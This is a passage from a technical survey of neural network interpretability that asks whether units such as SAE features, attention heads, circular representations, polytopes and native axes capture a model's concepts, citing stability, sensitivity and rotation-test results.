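The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. Let "starts with L" lie along (1, 0) and everything else about lions along (0, 1), so that "lamp" is (1, 0) and "lion" is (1, 1). The penalty is lowest when a single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs "lion". That direction already includes the L, so the general "starts with L" feature must be inactive on "lion" to avoid counting the L twice. An encoder row of (1, −1) achieves this, since it gives 1 for "lamp" and 0 for "lion", while the decoder direction is still (1, 0). The reconstruction is right,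 but the feature that looks like "starts with L" actually detects "starts with L but isn't lion".

A researcher who checks only the texts that activate the feature won't notice the cases it misses, because all the texts they see do start with L. Tian, Tian and Hu looked for such missed cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025). They showed a language model some texts that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. In an SAE with a million features, they found 1,347 that had very good descriptions. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters couldn't distinguish 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature from texts that did, so bad imitations don't explain the result.

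That is only about 6% of the well-described features, but the features tested may have been the simpler ones. Tian and colleagues had to discard most of the million-feature SAE's features before testing because they were too rare or didn't respond to short excerpts. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger, across seven types of SAE. A larger dictionary captures more of the layer, but its features are, on average, less reliable signs of their concepts.

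### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE's features were the network's own parts, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights should learn roughly the same features.

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both gave the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is still close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are almost always near 90 degrees apart. By this test, 42% of features were shared for a model with 160 million parameters, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. SAEs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.

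Many of the features without a counterpart in another SAE had good descriptions. Among nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Any single SAE therefore misses many interpretable features that another run would have found.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and asked how often each feature reappears. They compared only decoder directions, which makes a match easier, and got a more encouraging answer. A typical feature came back in about three quarters of the other runs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

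| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The oldest design is the most reproducible but the worst at reconstruction. More training improves stability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

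Unstable features have less effect on the network. They are active less than half as often as stable ones, so to compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Unstable features also tend to track superficial things like punctuation and fragments of words.

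Individual unstable features don't reappear, but together they occupy nearly the same region of the layer's space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 concepts had directions of their own and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs can represent such a plane with different sets of directions and still reconstruct it well. In cases like this, the plane is what can be reproduced, and there is no special reason to count any single feature in it as a unit.

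Stability also separates trained networks from random ones, which the description scores in Heap and colleagues' tests often failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. The features that keep reappearing in a trained model therefore seem to reflect something the model has learned.

### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues, whose random baselines appeared in February 2026, also tested SAEs on artificial data with known directions. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as some concepts do in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true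 directions, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A fairly good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true directions.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random directions or a random encoder. These are the results for one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing one fact about a city |
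|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 37° of random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within 18° of random | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test picks the one feature that best predicts a property such as whether a review is positive, and guessing would score 0.5.

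Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the random versions "match" the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in 30 out of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on detection and 20 on editing. Fixing the directions completely made editing much worse. Even the 37-degree limit lets a direction reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point.

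The table does show that the detection test barely distinguishes a properly trained SAE, which scores 0.72, from one with completely random directions, which scores 0.69. The scores are probably this close because a dictionary of more than 70,000 features contains many chance matches. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against SAEs themselves.

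### Are the most active features the clearest?

Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) proposes that the features of a good dictionary should together form a set of "atomic interpretable units". This leads to five requirements: each feature should represent one concept, no two features should represent the same concept, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, no feature should be dead, and only a few features should be active at once.

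They applied these requirements to more than 600 SAEs, and paid particular attention to dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Activation is spread very unevenly across SAE features. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of all activation. An average that weights every feature equally can therefore look good even if the most active features score poorly.

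To test whether a feature stands for one concept, Zhang and Wang gave a language model the feature's description and three texts, one from each of the low, middle and high parts of its activation range, and asked it to order the texts by activation. The model's accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The difference is statistically significant and remained when they compared features that are active equally often, but it is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it.

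The evidence of duplication is stronger. Dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-copies as the average active feature, judging by decoder directions. Some of these copies split a single function between them, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. In one SAE, a feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose" have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the two are rarely active together. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the same word, "aim", more likely in most of the test prompts, so the two features look like one unit when judged by their effects rather than by when they activate.

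Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation. Their measure doesn't quite support this, because it is a feature's share of the SAE's activation, not its share of the effect on the output. They acknowledge that meeting all five requirements wouldn't show how later layers use a feature.

### Useful without being unique

Most of these researchers don't conclude that SAEs are worthless. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the layer, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

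This is a reasonable reply. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the one with nine colored shapes is better for finding out whether a network mishandles blue squares, and the one with six features is needed to find out how the network processes color. The base64 example also shows that SAEs can find distinctions nobody thought to look for, which a probe can't do.

Instability may be partly fixable too. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After a little more training, this dictionary reconstructed the layer almost as well as an ordinary SAE. The method requires several training runs instead of one, and it makes the dictionary more reproducible but doesn't make its features more atomic.

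But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that SAE features are *the* units of a network. If the right dictionary depends on the task, then the units depend partly on what the researcher wants to know. Zhang and Wang's requirements rest on the assumption that each layer has some appropriate number of concepts, and nobody knows how to find that number. Leask and colleagues say their methods can't identify it either, or even determine which dictionary size to use for a given task.

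## Attention heads and other candidates that are not a single number

Neurons, channels, directions and SAE features all give one number per input, or a grid of numbers that a researcher can condense into one. Attention heads don't, nor do some other proposed units, such as planes, curved surfaces and whole regions of a layer's space.

### What an attention head computes

A head works on the current token and all the tokens before it. It multiplies each token's residual stream by a value matrix $W_V$, which gives a shorter value vector $v_k$ for token $k$. It also compares the current token $q$ with each of these tokens and turns the results into attention weights $A_{qk}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is

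$$o_q = W_O \sum_k A_{qk}\, v_k$$

An attention head takes a weighted average of the value vectors, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts that average into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream.

Induction heads are a well-known kind of attention head. When the current token has occurred before, an induction head puts most of its attention weight on the token that followed the earlier occurrence and makes that token more likely to come next. If a text begins with "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

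Value vectors often have 64 or 128 entries. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses the usual size, which is the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads in the layer. For the smallest GPT-2, this is 768/12 = 64. At the thousandth token of a text, one of its heads produces 1,000 attention weights and an averaged value vector with 64 entries.

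None of these numbers is *the* activation of the head, so NeuronEval has nothing to compare with its labels. Oikarinen and colleagues leave out attention heads for this methodological reason and don't deny that heads have functions.

### Why a head's values are not like neurons

One could try treating the 64 averaged values as 64 neurons. The trouble is that a head has no nonlinear function between $W_V$ and $W_O$ that acts on each value separately. We can therefore rotate all the value vectors by $R$ and build the opposite rotation into the output matrix:

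$$(W_O R^T) \sum_k A_{qk}\,(R v_k) = W_O R^T R \sum_k A_{qk}\, v_k = W_O \sum_k A_{qk}\, v_k$$

Say an induction head has value vectors with only two entries. It gives "Ada", "Lovelace" and "wrote" the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and their value vectors are (0, 1), (2, 1) and (0, −1). The average is (1.6, 0.8). Now apply the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The value vectors become (0.6, 0.8), (2.2, −0.4) and (−0.6, −0.8), and their weighted average is (1.76, −0.32). The second coordinate of the average is 0.8 in one network and −0.32 in the other, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

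Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, use this freedom to line up the heads of separately trained models before merging them. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) allows any change of basis that the output matrix can undo, not only rotations. It concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the value and output matrices, not the individual value directions.

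Bento and Seabra (2026), in *GaugeQuant*, use this freedom to compress models. They look for rotations that let them round a model's weights to fewer bits with less damage. At full precision, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 4.08 with or without the learned rotations. After they rounded the weights to four bits, it was 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without. Rotating the heads adds no computation when the model runs. They also rotated the MLP neurons, but this requires an extra multiplication on each run because the nonlinear function prevents them from building the whole change into the weights.

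Many current models encode each token's position by rotating pairs of entries in the vectors that a head compares to set its attention weights. Fewer rotations of these vectors then leave the attention weights unchanged, because only rotations within those pairs do so.

Some new designs also remove the freedom in the values. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate between the value and output matrices and attributes the improvement in performance largely to the nonlinearity. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, describes a gate that multiplies each value by its own number between 0 and 1 just before the output matrix. In the example above, a gate of (1, 0) turns (1.6, 0.8) into (1.6, 0). In the rotated network, the same gate turns (1.76, −0.32) into (1.76, 0), which becomes (1.41, 1.06) when the rotation is undone, so the two networks no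 longer agree. In a model with such gates, the case for treating a head's individual values as units is about as strong as the case for neurons.

### Ways to get single numbers from a head

A researcher can still reduce a head to one number per input. The table shows three ways to do this for the same imaginary head on three texts. The size is the length of the output vector, assuming that $W_O$ preserves lengths, and the projection measures how far the output points towards "Lovelace".

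| Text | Largest attention weight | Size of output | Projection on "Lovelace" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada Lovelace wrote … Ada" | 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| "Grace Hopper wrote … Grace" | 0.8 | 1.79 | 0 |
| A text with no repeated word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The attention weight shows where information came from but not what the information was. It can also be high when the head does almost nothing. Because the weights must add up to 1, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text when there is nothing to copy, a pattern known as an attention sink. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is too.

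The output's size separates the third text from the others but doesn't distinguish "Lovelace" from "Hopper". The projection does distinguish them, but it covers only the word that the researcher chose, and it is 0 for the second text even though the head did the same thing there. No number in the table expresses "copies the word that came next last time", because this description relates the attention weights to the content of the output.

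The head's weights can suggest which directions to project on. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses the singular vectors of the matrix that sets the attention weights. These are the pairs of directions that the matrix matches most strongly. For some GPT-2 heads, they correlate with features of words that matter for the task under study. The method suits heads that respond to a few specific properties, but it is less suited to others, such as those that detect whether two tokens are identical, since almost any property of a token might matter for that.

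*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) joins the averaged values of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trains an SAE on it. Each feature's reading begins as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it splits exactly into contributions from the heads. For example, a reading of 5 might be 4 from one head and 1 from the rest. With the attention weights held fixed, the reading also splits into contributions from earlier tokens.

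This gives single numbers that can be scored like any others, but the unit is now the SAE feature, and one feature may draw on several heads. The split also holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out half of what a head does, which is to compute those weights. It can show that the information came from "Lovelace" but not why the head gave "Lovelace" so much weight.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a replacement for the whole attention layer, called Lorsa, which has thousands of heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each head has its own attention weights but writes along a single direction, so it has one activation per token. Some of these heads are cleaner and more specific versions of known types, including induction heads. As with an SAE, the drawback is that the heads belong to a second network and not to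 the original.

### Heads as causes

Whole heads make more sense as units when studying what the network uses. In the formula for an indirect effect, $z$ can be a vector, so a researcher can replace a head's entire output with its average and measure how much less likely "Lovelace" becomes. This measures the head's importance as one number, even though the head has no single activation.

Mueller and colleagues find attention heads attractive for such tests because there are few of them. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads but 36,864 MLP neurons. Their survey lists heads that track syntax, heads that link words referring to the same thing, and heads that maintain connections across long texts. It also cites Olsson and colleagues, who connect attention heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input.

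However, Mueller and colleagues consider almost all heads polysemantic, so a head that acts as an induction head on one text may do something else on another. They add that when a researcher intervenes on one head, others can compensate. For example, one induction head might add 2 to the score for "Lovelace", and another in a later layer might add 2 only if the first hasn't. Removing both lowers the score by 2, but removing either alone doesn't change it, so someone who tested heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Other components, such as MLP blocks, may also compensate in this way, and Mueller and colleagues want researchers to find out how common this is outside heads.

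### Days of the week on a circle

A head outputs a vector because of how engineers designed it. Some concepts may need more than one number whatever the architecture. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day $n$ sits near

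$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate alone can't tell Tuesday from Sunday.

Any pair of numbers trivially needs two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they are independent of each other. A set of dog breeds with one axis per breed also fails, because a dog has only one breed. The circle passes because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other under any rotation of the axes.

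Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE features with similar directions and measuring how irreducible each group looked. Out of 1,000 groups for GPT-2, days of the week ranked ninth, years of the twentieth century fifteenth and months twenty-eighth. The researchers found few other interpretable examples and say they don't know why.

They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the representation of the day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that token's activations to their average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the token's activations in that layer, so the plane of the circle evidently carries the information about which day it is. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly,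 so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

Engels and colleagues called the circles the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give good reason to doubt this. When Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August, it seems to calculate 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February, rather than move halfway around the circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. In over 60% of such tests, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100. The circle for the answer didn't appear reliably at the end of the prompt until several layers after the addition.

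Both findings can be true, since the model may read the starting month from a circle and then add without using that circle. Feucht and colleagues found other circles in the addition step, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers. Some of the units in that step may therefore still be two-dimensional, but not the ones the calendar suggests.

### A ring or seven points?

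Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts, but those for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

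Their steering test is more decisive. They gave the model prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the representation of "Wednesday" halfway towards that of a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours. Uncertainty about the day didn't produce intermediate angles either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations stayed near one day's angle and moved towards the circle's centre.

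Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is really seven separate states. This revives the case for single numbers. Take the reading along Monday's direction, subtract 0.65 and apply a ReLU:

| Day | Reading along Monday | After subtraction and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0.35 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 | 0 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 | 0 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 | 0 |

Seven features like this one would identify the days, much as the triangle in the toy model of superposition stores three concepts in two dimensions. But Gupta and colleagues found that in real text, the words before a day's name can shift all seven points together, producing scatter of about 0.65 times the circle's radius. That is enough to cause errors with a fixed threshold, though it would also cause errors in reading the day from the angle.

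Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are also an unfair test of continuous units, because there are only seven of them. Colour or temperature might be different.

### Curved surfaces as units

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose treating geometric objects, not only directions, as the basic units of interpretability. In their model, a layer's activations are a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface. A single direction is the simplest case. In Llama 3.1 8B, colours appear to lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness along another dimension.

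An SAE can represent such a surface in two tidy ways. A small group of features can span the space that contains the surface, with the same group active at every point, or each feature can cover one patch, as the Monday feature covers one part of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that actual SAEs mix the two, with many redundant features that vary in how selective they are. They call this dilution.

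This could explain some of the problems with SAEs. A surface can be divided into patches in many equally good ways, so two training runs may well produce different patches. Amplifying one feature pushes the activations off the surface instead of along it, which could be why steering with single features often fails. To recover the whole surface, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of features whose activity is strongly linked, including features that tend not to be active together.

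The explanation fits the shared plane that Gerasimov and colleagues built into their artificial data, where SAEs agreed on the plane but not on the features within it. It is less clear how many concepts in real networks are like this. Bhalla and colleagues say that the word "manifold", the mathematical term for such surfaces, is "partly hope". To support the idea, they steered between points such as Wednesday and Thursday and saw the output change smoothly. But Gupta and colleagues got smooth changes only when they steered close to the output. When they steered at an early layer, the output changed in abrupt steps, so smoothness at one layer is weak evidence that the points in between mean anything.

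A model may also store some concepts without any fixed direction or surface. Mueller and colleagues mention features encoded in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. A length is a single number, so Oikarinen and colleagues' definition would allow it as a unit, but no linear probe or ordinary SAE feature could represent it.

### Polytopes

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, object to directions as units because their meaning can depend on scale. When they multiplied a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar by a large enough number, an image classifier classified the picture as a cheetah, although the direction of the activations hadn't changed.

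The reason is that scaling can switch later neurons on or off. Consider two ReLU neurons, one active when $x > 1$ and the other when $y > 1$. They divide the plane into four regions:

| Point $(x, y)$ | First neuron | Second neuron | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.9) | off | off | 00 |
| (1.2, 1.8) | on | on | 11 |
| (0.6, 1.8) | off | on | 01 |
| (1.2, 0.9) | on | off | 10 |

The first two points lie in the same direction but in different regions. Within a region, the same neurons are on for every point, so the network just multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and Black and colleagues call its string of zeros and ones a spline code. They suggest that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes in which the network treats inputs similarly.

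The first of three predictions that Black and colleagues tested was that small regions would have a single meaning even where directions did not. When they grouped inputs by spline code, many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of words for patients in medical trials. But directions from an older statistical method also mostly had a single meaning, so the result doesn't favour polytopes over directions much.

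They also expected more boundaries between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was missing from an untrained network.

The prediction about scaling was the least successful, which is awkward because scaling motivated the proposal. Black and colleagues expected the classifier to change its answer where boundaries are dense. They found dense boundaries when they shrank the activations, but when they enlarged the activations, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse.

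Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can go through them one by one. Black and colleagues say they aren't sure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that polytopes don't yet break a network's representations into features that people can understand independently. Many current language models use smooth activation functions like Swish, which have no sharp boundary between on and off, so the approach would need regions with softer boundaries.

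### The case for single numbers

Single numbers have a considerable practical advantage, because researchers can rank, score and compare them with the methods that NeuronEval brings together. These methods don't carry over easily to a plane. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and we record each day's angle, starting at 0 for Monday and increasing through Sunday. The angle identifies Thursday perfectly, but if all days are equally common, its correlation with the label "Thursday" is zero, because Thursday is in the middle of the range. The correlation is higher for Sunday, even though Sunday is no easier to identify from the angle.

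A larger unit can nearly always explain more, so limiting units to single numbers also keeps researchers from improving an explanation just by enlarging the unit. Mueller and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a researcher replaces all of a layer's values with those from another input and the model produces the other input's output. The whole layer passes any such test of causation, but calling it one unit explains nothing. Anyone who proposes a two-dimensional unit needs to show that the second dimension is necessary. Engels and colleagues try to do this with a test of irreducibility, although they note that it uses only statistics, not interventions.

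Larger units are also harder to find. According to Mueller and colleagues, finding a subspace usually requires a specific hypothesis about how the model does the task and pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept being studied. The search may also find a subspace for a concept that the model doesn't have.

Convenience and caution are good reasons to try single numbers first, but a network may not represent everything that way. If Bhalla and colleagues are right about colour, a researcher who describes SAE features one at a time will get a long list of narrow colour detectors, each with a good score, and may never notice the surface that connects them.

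## Whether a network's own axes mean more than other directions

If randomly chosen axes match concepts as well as a layer's native ones, there is little point in examining the layer one neuron at a time. Szegedy and colleagues concluded in 2013 that random axes do about as well, after looking at a few of the images that most strongly activated each direction. Later researchers tested this more carefully by rotating the axes.

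### How the rotation test works

Researchers can test whether a layer's native axes are special by applying a random rotation to its activations. The matrix $X$ holds the activations on many inputs, with one row per input and one column per axis. Multiplying it by a random rotation $Q$ changes the individual axes but preserves the distance between any two inputs and everything that a weighted sum of the values could detect. Researchers then compare how well single axes match something outside the layer, such as human labels or the neurons of another network, before and after the rotation. The native axes are arbitrary if the match scores stay the same and special if they fall, in which case the layer is said to have a privileged basis.

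Rotation can also improve a match. The toy layer's activations are (4, 3) for the dog picture and (3, −4) for the car picture. Turning the axes by about 37 degrees changes these to (5, 0) and (0, −5). The distance between the two pictures stays 7.07, but now one axis responds only to the dog and the other only to the car. In a layer with hundreds of axes, a random rotation will almost never produce axes that match this well, so random rotations show how well axes with no special status would match.

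Most of the usual ways to compare two networks can't detect any of this, because they ignore rotations by design. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, contrast two distances between layers $X$ and $Y$:

$$d_{\text{rotate}} = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert, \qquad d_{\text{reorder}} = \min_{P} \lVert X - YP \rVert$$

One distance between two layers allows any rotation $Q$ of the second layer before the comparison, while another allows only a reordering $P$ of its neurons. If the layers have the same geometry but different axes, the first distance is zero and the second is not. Khosla and Williams extended the second distance to layers of different sizes and found that single neurons in the deep layers of separate networks resemble each other more than expected by chance.

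### Vision and hearing

Bau and colleagues ran an early version of the test in Network Dissection. They randomly rotated the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted the distinct concepts that single axes matched. The count fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer held the same information. They also tried partial rotations, and the count fell more as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues report a significant drop in both networks they tested.

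This is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for these layers and labels. But random axes are a weak comparison, because in a layer with 256 channels, each one mixes all the channels, with weights of about 1/16. A concept that needs a combination of three channels would be just as hard to find after the rotation as a concept with its own channel. The test shows that channels match the labels better than arbitrary directions do, but not whether well-chosen directions would match them better than channels.

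Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated a small image classifier's values before the nonlinear function instead of after it. They then froze the rotated layers and retrained the later ones. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. This fits the earlier argument that a ReLU makes the choice of axes matter.

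However, Brown and colleagues found that separately trained networks do not end up with the same axes. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one, choosing the pairing that gave the best overall match. The pairs matched no better in wider networks, and in all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. An axis can therefore be very important in one network without having a counterpart in another.

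Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues are more optimistic about counterparts than Brown and colleagues. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), they studied vision and hearing and found consistent axes across individual brains, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same sense. The two groups may disagree mostly because they use different baselines. Khosla and colleagues compare native axes with rotated axes of the same trained network, whereas Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones. Two networks could match poorly against the untrained baseline and still match better than they would after a rotation.

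Khosla and colleagues found possible reasons why the same axes recur: the native axes keep fewer neurons active, need less wiring to later stages, and generalize better under biologically realistic constraints. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that hard tasks have so few good solutions that networks solving them develop matching individual neurons. The argument applies only where a nonlinear function acts on each value separately, so it doesn't cover a transformer's residual stream.

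### Twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the test to the residual streams of 12 language models from six families. The models range from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers. The other three belong to the Mamba family, which has a different design without attention.

De Varda and colleagues matched each axis or measurement in the target to the single model axis that correlated with it most strongly, ignoring sign, on one set of inputs. Their score is the average correlation of these pairs on new inputs. They computed it for the native axes and for ten random rotations. They also used training to search for the rotation with the highest score, which shows how much room for improvement there is.

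De Varda and colleagues first ran 627 sentences through Pythia-160M and compared its axes with those of 11 other models and of a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. The average score was 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs. The two Pythia-160M models matched best, at 0.30, although rotation lowered their score about as much as it did for the other pairs.

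Random axes probably score as high as 0.25 because a few shared patterns account for much of a layer's variation, so almost any axis picks them up. In the late layers of the largest GPT-2, for instance, every native axis has a component along one common direction. The scoring rule may also inflate the scores for both native and rotated axes. Khosla and Williams warn that a wide layer looks similar to everything when several target neurons can share a partner. This shouldn't affect the difference between the two scores, since rotation doesn't change a layer's width.

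De Varda and colleagues also compared the models with the brains of volunteers who had read the same sentences in a scanner, in two experiments. They matched each model with the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded most reliably in the language areas. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the other, and all 12 models did worse in both. The scores are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in these voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only about 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

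The third kind of target was a set of linguistic properties that people can name:

| Property | Native score minus random | Models with native ahead | Score of best shared rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct category ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
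| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.58 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The native axes beat random ones on average for every property and at each of four depths. But the best rotation beat the native axes in all 12 models on every target, usually by a wide margin. The margin was smaller for the brain. When de Varda and colleagues included all the voxels in the language areas, the native axes were about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation. They call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

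De Varda and colleagues fitted a single rotation to all the properties together to check whether the best rotation's advantage came from using a different set of axes for each property. The single rotation did as well as the separate ones to within 0.015.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. The properties come to 23 yes-or-no labels and ratings, and even the smallest models have 768 axes, so there is plenty of room for each property to have its own axis. The search was also fitted to the labels, much as a linear probe is, while the native axes were not. The wide margin shows that a weighted sum of axes contains a lot of information that single axes lack, but not that the model actually uses some better set of axes.

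### Sparse readouts and training

De Varda and colleagues also asked how many axes it takes to read a property from a layer. They fitted a weighted sum of all the axes to each property and measured how unequal the weights were. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on a few axes in the native basis than after random rotations. This concentration might limit interference, because a model could change one function without disturbing the axes that matter for another, but they didn't test that. As with any probe, later layers may not read the properties this way.

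The advantage of native axes is mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues followed pairs of Pythia models in five sizes through 29 points in training. Before training, the advantage over random axes was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero, and by the end it was 0.014. It grew most after about 60 billion tokens of text and was still growing when training stopped. In the larger models, the advantage increased slowly, while the match between axes rose early, fell and partly recovered.

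### Special axes with several meanings

Suppose two separately trained networks both had the toy layer. Each axis would match its counterpart perfectly, and rotating one network would spoil the match. The rotation test would therefore count the axes as special, even though the first neuron responds to both the dog and the car in each network. De Varda and colleagues also note that a privileged axis carries more information about a target than a random direction does, but may carry information about several other things.

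Matching axes with named properties doesn't close this gap, because an axis that tracks how pleasant a word is might track punctuation just as well. The score is also an average, so a difference of 0.021 could come from every axis matching slightly better or from a few axes matching very closely. Only the second case would make it worthwhile to study particular axes one by one.

De Varda and colleagues also did not test the MLP neurons that Cammarata or Tigges and colleagues recommend as units. They tested the residual stream, where no nonlinear function makes the axes special as it does for MLP neurons. The small differences in the residual stream are therefore a poor guide to how special MLP neurons are.

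### Why the residual stream should have no special axes

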